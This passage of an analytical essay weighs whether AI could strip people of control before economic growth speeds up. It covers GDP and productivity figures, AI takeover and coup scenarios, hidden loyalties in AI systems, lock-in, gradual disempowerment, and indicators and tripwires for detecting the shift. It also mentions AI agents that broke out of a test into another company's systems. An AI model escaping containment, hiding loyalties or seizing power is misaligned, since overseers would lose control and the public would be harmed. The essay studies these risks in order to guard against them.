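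The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated how much this spending has raised GDP, using the large model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve uses for its forecasts. His paper, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, and imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that excess. In the simulation, the extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

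Rising share prices had a larger effect, because they made households richer and more willing to spend. Together, the data centre and stock market booms raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Since the data centre boom began in mid-2024, this adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth on average. Furman estimates that if both booms ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year.

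The estimate depends on the share that companies import. Furman assumes 75 percent, while economists at the Federal Reserve put it at about half. If companies import half, the same extra spending would leave 0.65 percent of GDP for American producers, before any effect on the rest of the economy. Data centres may also displace other projects. In Furman's figures, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

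Building on this scale runs into physical limits. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve's research, puts the delivery time for some gas turbines at more than five years, up from two. Prices of a group of consumer goods that includes computers and software rose almost 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year over the previous three years. Such shortages slow both the spread of AI through the economy and the training of stronger AI, so they don't clearly favour either order.

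### Growth from using AI

The effect of using AI is harder to find. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has so far had only a small effect on total productivity growth, though they expect large and lasting gains eventually. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

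Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, but was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026, unit labour costs decline* (2026). These figures predate the upward revision to GDP, which will probably raise them. Since late 2019, productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

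AI can't explain most of that improvement, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, three years into the faster period. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Soto and colleagues find that productivity grew faster in industries with a lot of work that AI could do, such as finance and information, but those industries were already growing faster.

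One reason the effect is small is that most people use AI only lightly. By early 2026 more than 40 percent of American workers used it at work, but only about 10 percent did so every day, according to 金融界. If those daily users earned average wages and became 10 percent more productive, while nobody else did, total output would rise about 1 percent. Spread over three years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, less than the latest revision to a single quarter's growth figure. AI could therefore make a real difference to millions of people without a visible effect on GDP.

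Results from surveys of firms vary much more. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 20 percent of American businesses report using AI, compared with 58 to 78 percent in other surveys, partly because the surveys use different questions and include different firms. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". The executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than those measured at their firms. The J-curve described earlier and wishful thinking could each explain some of that difference.

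In software, a large gain from AI can shrink before it reaches customers. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find others who want it.

The same losses could occur inside AI companies, in which case the amount of code Claude writes would greatly overstate how much it speeds up research. But an AI company can measure many improvements automatically, and it doesn't need to attract new customers before using a better research tool. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results are therefore stronger evidence for a slow effect on output than for slow AI research.

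The clearest changes in employment are among young people. According to 金融界, research cited in the Federal Reserve paper found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers. Employers had mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff. These occupations make up a limited part of the workforce, so the change hardly affects total employment.

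Workers' share of output in the United States also fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If AI caused the fall, that would suggest economic power was moving to the owners of capital before growth accelerated. But many things affect workers' share, so a record low alone doesn't show that AI was responsible.

Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. The 2026 figures are consistent with that forecast, but they are also consistent with growth accelerating sharply in 2029. They do show that AI good enough to lead part of its developers' research had not yet produced a visible jump in output.

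### From AI capability to cyberattacks

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. The company's 2025 framework defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In February OpenAI had released the first model that it placed, as a precaution, at the level below. American economic growth stayed within its usual range during the seven months between the two announcements.

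OpenAI began giving selected organisations access to Astra two days after the announcement, but restricted its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A company can start using such abilities within days, whereas raising national output requires thousands of firms to change how they work. The restrictions make misuse by outsiders less likely, but they also keep most of the ability out of the economy and let one company decide who has it, so GDP would reflect little of the resulting change in power.

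OpenAI made the classification itself, but outside testing also points to rapid progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, reported in May 2026 that AI was improving at the institute's cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. It also estimated from METR's measure that the length of software tasks AI can complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that continued for a year, a one-hour limit would rise to about seven hours.

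These measurements still don't show how easily AI could defeat a real opponent. Test targets often lack staff to notice and respond to an attack, and a long software task differs from a long campaign against people who fight back. But in July 2026 AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, so the danger isn't confined to simulations.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. But an attack may require only one organisation with a capable model, while effective defence requires many organisations to install fixes and change their procedures. Slow adoption could hold back both economic growth and protection against attacks. For a time, AI might change the balance between attackers and defenders much more than it changes output.

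As with Jones's weak links, even an attack that does enormous damage doesn't give the attacker lasting power. The cyber evidence would support Kokotajlo's view only if it showed that AI could use access to computers to gain and keep control over money, weapons or institutions.

### From AI capability to political influence

Persuasion could be a more direct route to political power because it works through people who already have authority. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are more convincing evidence than a survey of opinions would be because they cost people money.

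For every $100 a canvasser raises, an AI system would raise nearly $300 in the same number of conversations, and a company could run thousands of copies of it at once. Like the propaganda in Kokotajlo's example, even a very successful fundraising campaign might not raise GDP, because a donation only moves money from one person to another.

The experiment shows that AI can influence what individual people do, but not that a group could use it to take over a government. The participants had agreed to take part, while voters in an election can ignore a message or distrust whoever sent it. Rival campaigns can use the same technology, and a person who gives money once may not change their long-term loyalties.

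By late 2026, AI had become much better at cyberattacks and persuasion, but economic growth had not accelerated. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation that the abilities important for power can come before faster growth. It also fits Christiano's view, which allows these abilities to improve for years while AI is still too weak to take over. Christiano would be wrong about the order if AI became able to seize control while growth was still close to its old trend. None of the evidence shows that people have passed a point of no return, or that an AI or a group using one could take power quickly against determined opposition.

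## Whether there is a point of no return and whether anyone would notice it

Suppose AI systems run most of a country's tax collection in 2035, and many citizens want people to take the work back. They could fail because nobody still knows how to do it, because retraining thousands of officials would cost more than voters would pay, or because the ministers who could order the change don't want it. A forecaster could call the handover irreversible in all three cases but would mean something different in each. The argument that people could pass a point of no return before growth accelerates depends on which one the forecaster means.

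### What "irreversible" has to mean

If "irreversible" means impossible to undo, human extinction qualifies but few political changes do. People could in principle still undo them until an AI or a ruler can physically prevent all resistance. Under this strict definition, the point of no return comes late, possibly well after growth has accelerated.

If "no return" means that undoing a change would take more sacrifice than people will accept, a society can pass the point of no return and later find that it can turn back after all, because people accept more sacrifice when they are frightened. In early 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks, at a cost almost nobody would have accepted a few months before. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test for practically irreversible change has the same weakness, since it partly depends on people lacking the will to reverse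 the change, and a scare can give them that will.

The early-threshold argument is strongest if "irreversible" means that the people who would want to undo a change no longer can. After a coup, for example, the winner could restore elections but doesn't want to, and the people who want to can't. Kokotajlo uses this meaning in his companion essay, where the people who lose their ability to act are "we AI risk reducers". As Christiano pointed out, the date of the point of no return then depends on whose ability counts. A few hundred worried researchers could lose all influence over AI while a government that later came to share their worries could still shut down the data centres.

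*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it depends on who is in control and at what level. A city that can't run its buses without an AI supplier has lost control of its timetable, but it may still be able to change supplier. By this definition, people have been losing degrees of control for a long time, and AI far below superintelligence can add to the loss. This makes loss of control too common to count as a point of no return unless it affects people's most important goals.

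According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Spaniards had little influence over their government for almost four decades under Francisco Franco, but regained it after he died in 1975. Kokotajlo's scenarios give reasons to think that people could lose influence quickly, but it is much harder to show that they could never get it back.

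### Seizures of power by AI or by people

GDP might show no warning signs before a sudden AI takeover of the kind Yudkowsky expects. An AI could make its plans on computers that companies already run for other purposes, so its preparations would add nothing unusual to output.

A small group of people could also use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who want to take over a country have always needed many others to cooperate. When hard-liners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, they failed partly because soldiers refused to attack the parliament building in Moscow. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are particularly concerned about three conditions:

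- A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person instead of the law.
- Someone at an AI company secretly builds a loyalty into its systems, which the army or government then adopts.
- A few people have exclusive access to much more capable AI than anyone else.

GDP growth could stay ordinary until the coup. The United States spends roughly 3 percent of its GDP on its military, and statisticians value government services mainly by their cost. Replacing soldiers with cheaper AI could therefore slightly lower measured output. The obstacle to an early coup is that plotters would still need some human soldiers for physical work, although AI could help to watch them and find the ones likely to disobey.

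### Whether AI could make institutions last

Past dictatorships ended, so a coup is a point of no return only if its winners can keep power in a way that earlier rulers could not. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky lists what stopped earlier rulers from keeping their societies unchanged. They died, new generations with other values replaced their supporters, and they could not watch everyone. Natural disasters, the desire for improvement and outside attacks also brought change. He thinks advanced technology could remove most of these sources of change, although he says he is far from confident in his thinking on this.

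Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because each generation reinterprets its instructions and the people who enforce them change their minds. An AI system can store its goals exactly, in many copies, and restore any copy that changes.

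To see how much copying helps, suppose each copy of an institution's goals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year. With one copy, the institution would lose its goals after about a thousand years on average. If it keeps three copies and corrects them each year to match the majority, it loses its goals only when at least two are corrupted in the same year, which happens about once in 330,000 years. With five copies, at least three must be corrupted in the same year, which happens about once in 100 million years.

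This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If they all contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Storing goals exactly also doesn't settle how to apply them to new situations, though an institution could restart a stored copy of its original AI and ask it.

Rivals are a more serious difficulty, because even a perfectly stable government can lose a war. Riedel's definition of lock-in, quoted in *What is lock in*, avoids the problem by requiring a single decision-maker at the highest level whose values don't change. Karnofsky suggests that competition could end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up territory, or if defence became much easier than attack. He also notes that a society that avoids lock-in can still choose it later. If the chance of choosing it were 1 percent each decade,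 the cumulative chance over a thousand years would be 63 percent.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument makes very long-lasting institutions plausible, but only with AI far more capable than any that existed in 2026. A group that took power with weaker systems would have to keep it by ordinary means until it could build AI that capable. If AI research accelerated as much as some forecasters expect, that might take only a few years.

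### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a coup or an AI that seeks power. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, and the paper argues that this is largely because they need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of GDP and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. If AI does the work instead, the need for people disappears.

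The process starts with competition between companies. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can act faster than one where people check every decision, so cautious companies lose business. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes handing that work to AI even more attractive.

As wages shrink, people lose power as consumers. Companies make what buyers will pay for, so if AI-run businesses do more of the buying, production moves towards chips and power stations and away from what households want. People might still own many of these businesses, but ownership gives them little influence if they can't understand or overrule the AI managers' decisions.

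Governments have had reason to listen to citizens because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Once AI companies pay most of the taxes and AI does most of the policing and administration, governments lose much less by ignoring them. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live mainly on income from oil or other resources. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, uses the same comparison. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the last two. Saudi Arabia is a better example of people living comfortably with little say in government. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that strong existing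 institutions can survive the change, although Norway's government still depended on its citizens' work.

A similar change could happen in culture as AI produces more of what people read and watch and takes over roles such as adviser, therapist and companion. Ideas that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out because they needed healthy followers to spread them. AI could spread such ideas without healthy followers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never notice this loss, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. That is a real danger, but the argument is hard to test because people's contentment could mean either that AI has manipulated them or that they like the results.

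Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it restores people's buying power, but they then depend on the government for their living while the government depends much less on them.

GDP could grow quickly throughout. Suppose households direct 90 percent of an economy's spending and AI-run businesses direct the rest. If the economy grows 10 percent a year for twenty years while households' share falls to 30 percent, total output is 6.7 times as large and households can buy more than twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases like this, where people get richer but direct a smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

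Gradual disempowerment supports Kokotajlo's order less than the sudden routes do. It requires AI to replace people across much of the economy, which would normally raise output, so growth would probably accelerate before people had lost most of their influence. But they would find it hard to treat good economic news as a warning when slowing AI down would mean giving up large gains.

The exception is when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose AI takes over half of all paid work at 95 percent of the cost, and the displaced workers find no other jobs. If wages are 60 percent of GDP, workers lose income worth 30 percent of GDP, but the saving is only 1.5 percent of GDP. People could then lose much of their economic power without any noticeable acceleration in growth.

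### An invented decline in influence

The next table follows a hypothetical country through gradual disempowerment. It measures people's influence in a given year by the chance that they could restore human control of the economy and the state if they started trying then. One column assumes they use ordinary laws, and the other assumes an emergency effort on the scale of a war.

| Year | GDP growth | Chance of success with ordinary laws | Chance of success with an emergency effort |
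|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 60% | 90% |
| 2031 | 3% | 52% | 86% |
| 2032 | 4% | 43% | 80% |
| 2033 | 4% | 34% | 72% |
| 2034 | 5% | 25% | 62% |
| 2035 | 6% | 17% | 51% |
| 2036 | 7% | 11% | 40% |
| 2037 | 9% | 7% | 30% |
| 2038 | 11% | 4% | 21% |
| 2039 | 13% | 2% | 14% |
| 2040 | 15% | 1% | 9% |

Influence falls every year, but never suddenly. If the point of no return is the year in which an emergency effort's chance of success drops below 50 percent, it comes in 2036. With a cut-off of 75 percent it comes in 2033, and with a cut-off of 10 percent it comes in 2040. If people only ever used ordinary laws, their chance of success would drop below 50 percent in 2032.

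The cut-off also determines whether the point of no return comes before or after growth first exceeds 10 percent, which happens in 2038. For an emergency effort, the point of no return comes in 2036 with a cut-off of one half and in 2040 with a cut-off of 10 percent.

In reality, nobody could fill in the last two columns with much confidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and it acknowledges that this number doesn't show how influence is divided among people. A country's overall chance of success could look high but depend entirely on a few officials.

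### Objections to the idea of a threshold

If influence declines as smoothly as it does in the table, there may be no point of no return. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but waiting can still greatly reduce a government's chance of success, whether or not it crosses a threshold. A government in this country that acts in 2031 has an 86 percent chance of success with an emergency effort. If it waits until growth reaches 6 percent and acts when the figures come out in 2036, its chance is 40 percent.

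People may recognise a point of no return only in hindsight, so they can't easily test a forecast of one. Suppose someone predicts that it will come in 2032. If life looks normal in 2033, she can say that people have already passed it and haven't noticed. If people later restored human control, that would prove her wrong, but a failed attempt wouldn't prove her right, because a better one might have worked. She can make the forecast easier to check by predicting specific steps, such as an army letting AI choose targets without human approval by 2033, although people may still disagree about whether those steps lead to a loss of control.

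People have wrongly predicted before that political systems would last. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), James Burnham expected a few giant states run by managers to divide the world, with Germany dominating Europe. In 1979, the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that the century's history gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. In 1989, most of Eastern Europe's communist governments fell within months.

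Defenders of the early-threshold argument can answer that those regimes still needed people to run them, and AI could remove that need. That difference matters, but earlier forecasters also had reasons to think their own time was different. Their failures should lower confidence in any forecast of permanent control, though two famous mistakes are too incomplete a record to show by how much.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose jobs or influence may organise, strike, or vote for restrictions. Jedlička expects that conflict over advanced AI could transform societies before the AI itself arrives, and calls this sudden change a "social singularity".

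Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies and countries that restrain AI will lose to those that don't, and that AI companies will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, so they can't show that it would fail. In the invented country, a strong backlash in 2034 could raise people's chance of success again. Jedlička's argument doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a government could use the unrest to justify giving AI more power over policing.

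### Signs other than growth

People could watch directly for a loss of influence instead of waiting for growth to accelerate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring:

- AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision
- how much of the most widely consumed media AI creates, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are
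- how complex laws have become, and how far AI takes part in courts, policymaking and security forces
- whether voting and other democratic methods still change what governments do

Some evidence could come from how people use AI today. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in real conversations with chatbots. It warns that people working with AI could outcompete those working without it even if the results reflected human values less well. Important work would then gradually move away from what people value. But a person who relies too heavily on a chatbot can usually stop, and the paper distinguishes the patterns it studies from the more permanent and widespread loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

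Each of these measures can change without people losing influence. Laws were growing more complex long before AI. A company might let AI make most decisions while its managers can still overrule any of them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know at what level any of these measures becomes dangerous, or how to distinguish useful help from harmful replacement.

Governments could learn more by testing whether people can still take back control. A tax office could work without its AI systems for a week each year, and officials could record how often they overrule an AI decision and the change lasts. If the work done without AI took longer each year, or the office dropped the exercise because it had become too disruptive, that would be a clear sign of growing dependence.

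These signs would help least against a coup or a sudden takeover. More useful signs there include who has access to the most capable systems, whether outsiders can inspect those systems for hidden loyalties, and whether military AI will refuse illegal orders. People planning to seize power would have strong reasons to hide this information.

### Agreeing on actions in advance

Governments and companies can agree on what to do if a chosen measure reaches a certain level without first agreeing on when the point of no return will come. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls such agreements "if-then commitments". The trigger is a "tripwire", an AI ability that could pose a serious risk of catastrophe and would call for strong and possibly expensive safeguards.

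OpenAI's cyber levels, which led it to restrict GPT-6 Astra, work in a similar way. But OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the result and decided on the response. The Carnegie Endowment notes that most proposed tripwires have come from companies, which have given little explanation of how they chose them.

If people agree on a rule early, they can negotiate before they know who will lose from it, and they don't have to settle the argument about dates during a crisis. They may also have more power to pass it than they would later. *Position* argues for introducing its proposed tax early, before AI revenue removes governments' incentive to look after citizens. An early agreement can still fail, because a later government may repeal it or a richer AI industry may get it repealed.

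The choice of measure can matter as much as the action it triggers. Suppose the invented country has a law that requires an emergency effort once growth reaches 6 percent. Growth reaches that level in 2035, but the figure isn't available until 2036. If officials then need two years to carry out the law, the effort begins in 2038 with a 21 percent chance of success. If the law had instead been triggered in 2032 by a measure of AI's role in major decisions, the effort could have begun in 2034 with a 62 percent chance.

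An early trigger will produce more false alarms, and disruptive ones would make people less willing to respond the next time. One solution is to match how disruptive the response is to the strength of the evidence. A modest rise in AI's share of corporate decisions could trigger outside audits and practice in working without AI, while a halt to new deployments could require several indicators to rise together. Companies might also avoid a trigger without reducing the danger, for example by paying someone to approve thousands of AI decisions a day without reading them.

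Even a good measure of lost influence would change too late to warn of a coup or sudden takeover, because the loss could happen in days. Governments would have to tie their safeguards to what AI can do or to decisions about where to use it. An army could require independent tests for hidden loyalties before it lets any AI system command weapons, whatever the growth figures.

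## How economists would measure the transition

A government that ties its response to an economic measure needs to know how long a real change would take to stand out from ordinary variation. For growth, this depends mainly on the size of the change.

### How long it takes to detect faster growth

Suppose an economy normally grows 2 percent a year. Each year's growth varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is roughly American experience since the Second World War. An economist who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm can average the latest n years and announce an acceleration if the average exceeds

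2 + (1.645 × 2 / √n) percent

Growth has to exceed 5.3 percent in a single year to pass the test, but it only has to average more than 3.9 percent over three years. If the true growth rate has risen to 4 percent, three years of data give a slightly better than even chance of detecting the increase.

| New average growth | Chance that the first year passes | Years needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
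| 3% | 13% | 11 |
| 4% | 26% | 3 |
| 6% | 64% | 1 |
| 10% | 99% | 1 |

Economists would notice growth of 10 percent almost as soon as the figures came out, but they would need about six years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting growth of 4 percent, the lower end of Moll and Imas's baseline. AI could change a great deal in that time. At the AI Security Institute's estimated doubling rate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would increase about 380-fold in three years.

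Real figures are harder to interpret than those in the example. Good years tend to follow good years, and a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next would lengthen the three-year wait to about four. Quarterly data shorten the wait less than one might expect, because growth varies more from quarter to quarter than from year to year. Someone who tests every year separately for twenty years also has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

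Early figures can also be wrong. In a 2026 article described in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, Brynjolfsson argued that AI was already raising American productivity, which he thought had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025. He pointed to a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs and to fourth-quarter economic growth of 3.7 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put growth in that quarter at 0.5 percent, which makes output at the end of the year about 0.8 percent lower than his figure implies. Brynjolfsson said it takes several quarters to confirm a trend.

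### Nordhaus's six tests

Economists can also look for changes that should precede or accompany an acceleration. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) proposes six tests for an "economic singularity", which he dates to when growth passes 20 percent a year. He derives the tests from a model with two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software.

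The model's prediction depends on the elasticity of substitution between computers and labour. If it is above one, firms spend a growing share of their money on computers as computers improve. Computers also help to produce more computers, so growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck, and progress in computing eventually stops mattering for growth.

| What should happen | Why | What Nordhaus found |
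|---|---|---|
| The elasticity is above one | Otherwise labour limits output | Unclear, since estimates are close to one |
| Productivity growth rises | Better machines raise output faster than inputs | No: total factor productivity (TFP) growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Firms spend more on machines and less on workers | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Machines multiply and improve | No: capital fell slightly relative to output after 1960 |
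| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It improves fastest | Yes, but slowly |
| Statistics miss more and more productivity growth | Unrecorded digital improvements could hide an acceleration | No: industries that use information technology showed no surge |

Nordhaus estimated how long the trends in the two tests with positive results would take to reach the levels at which growth explodes. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives 80 percent of income. Capital's share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100. Information capital, on its trend, would take more than a century to reach the required level.

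These dates depend on extending recent trends, although his own model implies that the trends would speed up. At the simulation's elasticity of 1.25, each doubling of effective capital per worker (the amount of capital multiplied by its quality) raises the ratio of capital income to labour income by 15 percent. Capital's share then needs about 13 doublings to rise from 40 to 80 percent, which would take 65 years at five years per doubling but 13 years at one year per doubling. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up the doublings has little reason to accept the date of 2100. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that the paper relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model.

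Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were moving their spending towards goods that were getting cheaper quickly, which would raise average growth. Using American data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929, he found a slight shift the other way, towards slow-growing goods, which is the shift that concerns Trammell. Up to then, it had reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

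The final version, Nordhaus (2021), kept the conclusion that the singularity "is not near". According to the forum discussion, its tests include faster wage growth. Wages could rise quickly even if machines were replacing people. In the simulation, they eventually grow 200 percent a year while workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, so high pay would not prove that workers still mattered to the economy.

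In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus expects the shift of income away from workers to "flash warning signals" long before it is complete. It does so in his model, where capital's share of income rises for decades beforehand. But the model doesn't include anyone who could use AI to seize power during those decades.

### The Stanford tracker

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, turned Nordhaus's approach into a set of indicators that it updates monthly. Trammell is one of the researchers on the project, which the lab first called the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed the Transformation Tracker. In its June 2026 launch statement, the lab warned that traditional statistics can miss real shifts or reveal them well after they happen (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

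The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains why the tracker keeps only three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The lab leaves out the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to produce, and unrecorded productivity growth because regular data don't exist. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. The ratio could rise at first if firms build a lot of capital before it raises output much, then fall later as each machine produces more.

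The lab reaches twelve indicators by splitting information capital into three measures and adding output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, two measures of capital's share along the supply chain, and two measures of energy.

The lab compares each indicator with simulations of how it might have behaved without a transformation. It first estimates the indicator's trend, and how much high or low readings tend to persist, from data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many paths after 2019, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level. If the indicator's average over the past year is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated averages, the lab calls this strong evidence of transformation. Readings from the 80th to the 95th percentile are mild evidence, those at or below the 20th are contradictory, and the rest are neutral.

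Holding the trend flat from 2010 means that steady growth can count as strong evidence. Suppose an indicator was 30 percent in 2010 and has risen half a point every year since, reaching 38 percent in 2026. If 95 percent of the simulated values are below 35 percent, the lab counts 38 as strong evidence, even though the trend hasn't changed. The lab does this deliberately because it regards a trend's persistence as evidence in itself. That is reasonable for a transformation that began before 2010, but a strong reading therefore doesn't show that anything sped up after ChatGPT appeared.

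The update of 1 July 2026 gave these readings:

- Strong: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in firms' fixed assets.
- Mild: real interest rates, electricity generation, the share of information equipment in all equipment, and the share of software in the combined stock of software and research.
- Neutral: output growth, TFP growth, labour productivity growth, total energy use, and both supply-chain measures.

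The June version of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* classed real interest rates as neutral, for a total of two strong readings, three mild and seven neutral. The category for interest rates has since changed, but both versions describe them in the same words, as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range, so the change probably reflects a small movement across the boundary between categories.

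By chance alone, two or three of the twelve indicators would be at or above the 80th percentile. Six are, but several of these overlap; software, for example, appears in two. Both strong indicators continue old upward trends, and information equipment has only recovered to the share it had in the early 2000s. The measures closest to growth are all neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation, which is a fair reading of its data.

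### Capital's share along the supply chain

The supply-chain measures show how close machines are to reproducing without human labour. Imagine a factory that sells a robot for $100. It spends $50 on parts, pays its workers $10 and has $40 left for the owners of its buildings and machines. Capital receives 80 percent of the value that the factory adds. But if workers receive 60 percent of the money spent on parts, counting every supplier down to the mines, capital gets only $20 of that $50. In total it receives $60, or 60 percent of the price:

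supply-chain share = direct share + (share spent on inputs × inputs' own supply-chain share)

A capital share of 100 percent would mean that nobody was paid for work at any stage of production. If the product were the robots and other machines that do this work, those machines could multiply without labour, as in the model of machines that build machines. Stanford's researchers track the highest capital share in any industry and the share in electronics. The highest share is below its peak from earlier this century, and the share in electronics is flat or falling slightly.

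This is useful evidence on whether AI could survive without people. But a low share doesn't rule out an earlier loss of control, because an AI could rely on human workers instead of replacing them.

A high capital share can also mislead. Capital income includes profits from market power, so a chip company that doubled its prices would raise the share without automating anything. And a supply chain in which workers receive 1 percent of the income still depends on them if nobody else can do their jobs.

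### Real interest rates

Most of these indicators change only when the economy does, but interest rates can change as soon as investors expect a transformation. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that forecasters should therefore look for one in real interest rates, which are interest rates corrected for inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If enough people think either, they save less and borrow more, and lenders can charge higher rates. A simple version is

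real interest rate = impatience + (θ × expected growth in consumption) + yearly risk of catastrophe

where θ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose θ is 1 and impatience is 1 percent. Expected growth of 2 percent then gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent but people see a 5 percent chance each year that everyone will die, the rate is 8 percent.

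The ten-year interest rate may rise only slightly even when investors expect dramatic change. If they see a one in five chance that growth will be 8 points higher during the last five of the next ten years, the rate rises by only about 0.7 percentage points. A one in five chance of extinction within ten years would raise it by about 2.2 points. Because both expectations raise the rate, economists couldn't tell from a rise alone whether investors had become more hopeful about growth or more afraid of extinction.

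Other causes can easily produce or hide changes of that size:

- Governments and data centre companies can push rates up by borrowing more, whatever anyone believes about AI.
- Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down.
- Frightened investors often buy government bonds. Stanford's measure uses the yield on inflation-protected American bonds, so heavy buying could lower it just as people became more worried.
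- Most investors may simply be wrong, or may not have thought about AI much.

Economists disagree about whether interest rates would rise or fall once machines have taken over production. The Stanford researchers expect them to rise because each unit of capital would produce more. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus writes that real interest rates would fall to zero, which is hard to reconcile with his model, where output per unit of capital keeps growing. The argument for rising rates is stronger for the period before the transformation, when people are deciding how much to save for it.

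Interest rates could reflect a loss of control only if investors saw it coming and expected it to kill or impoverish them. If investors expected to remain rich but powerless, rates might not change.

### Labour income and early changes in employment

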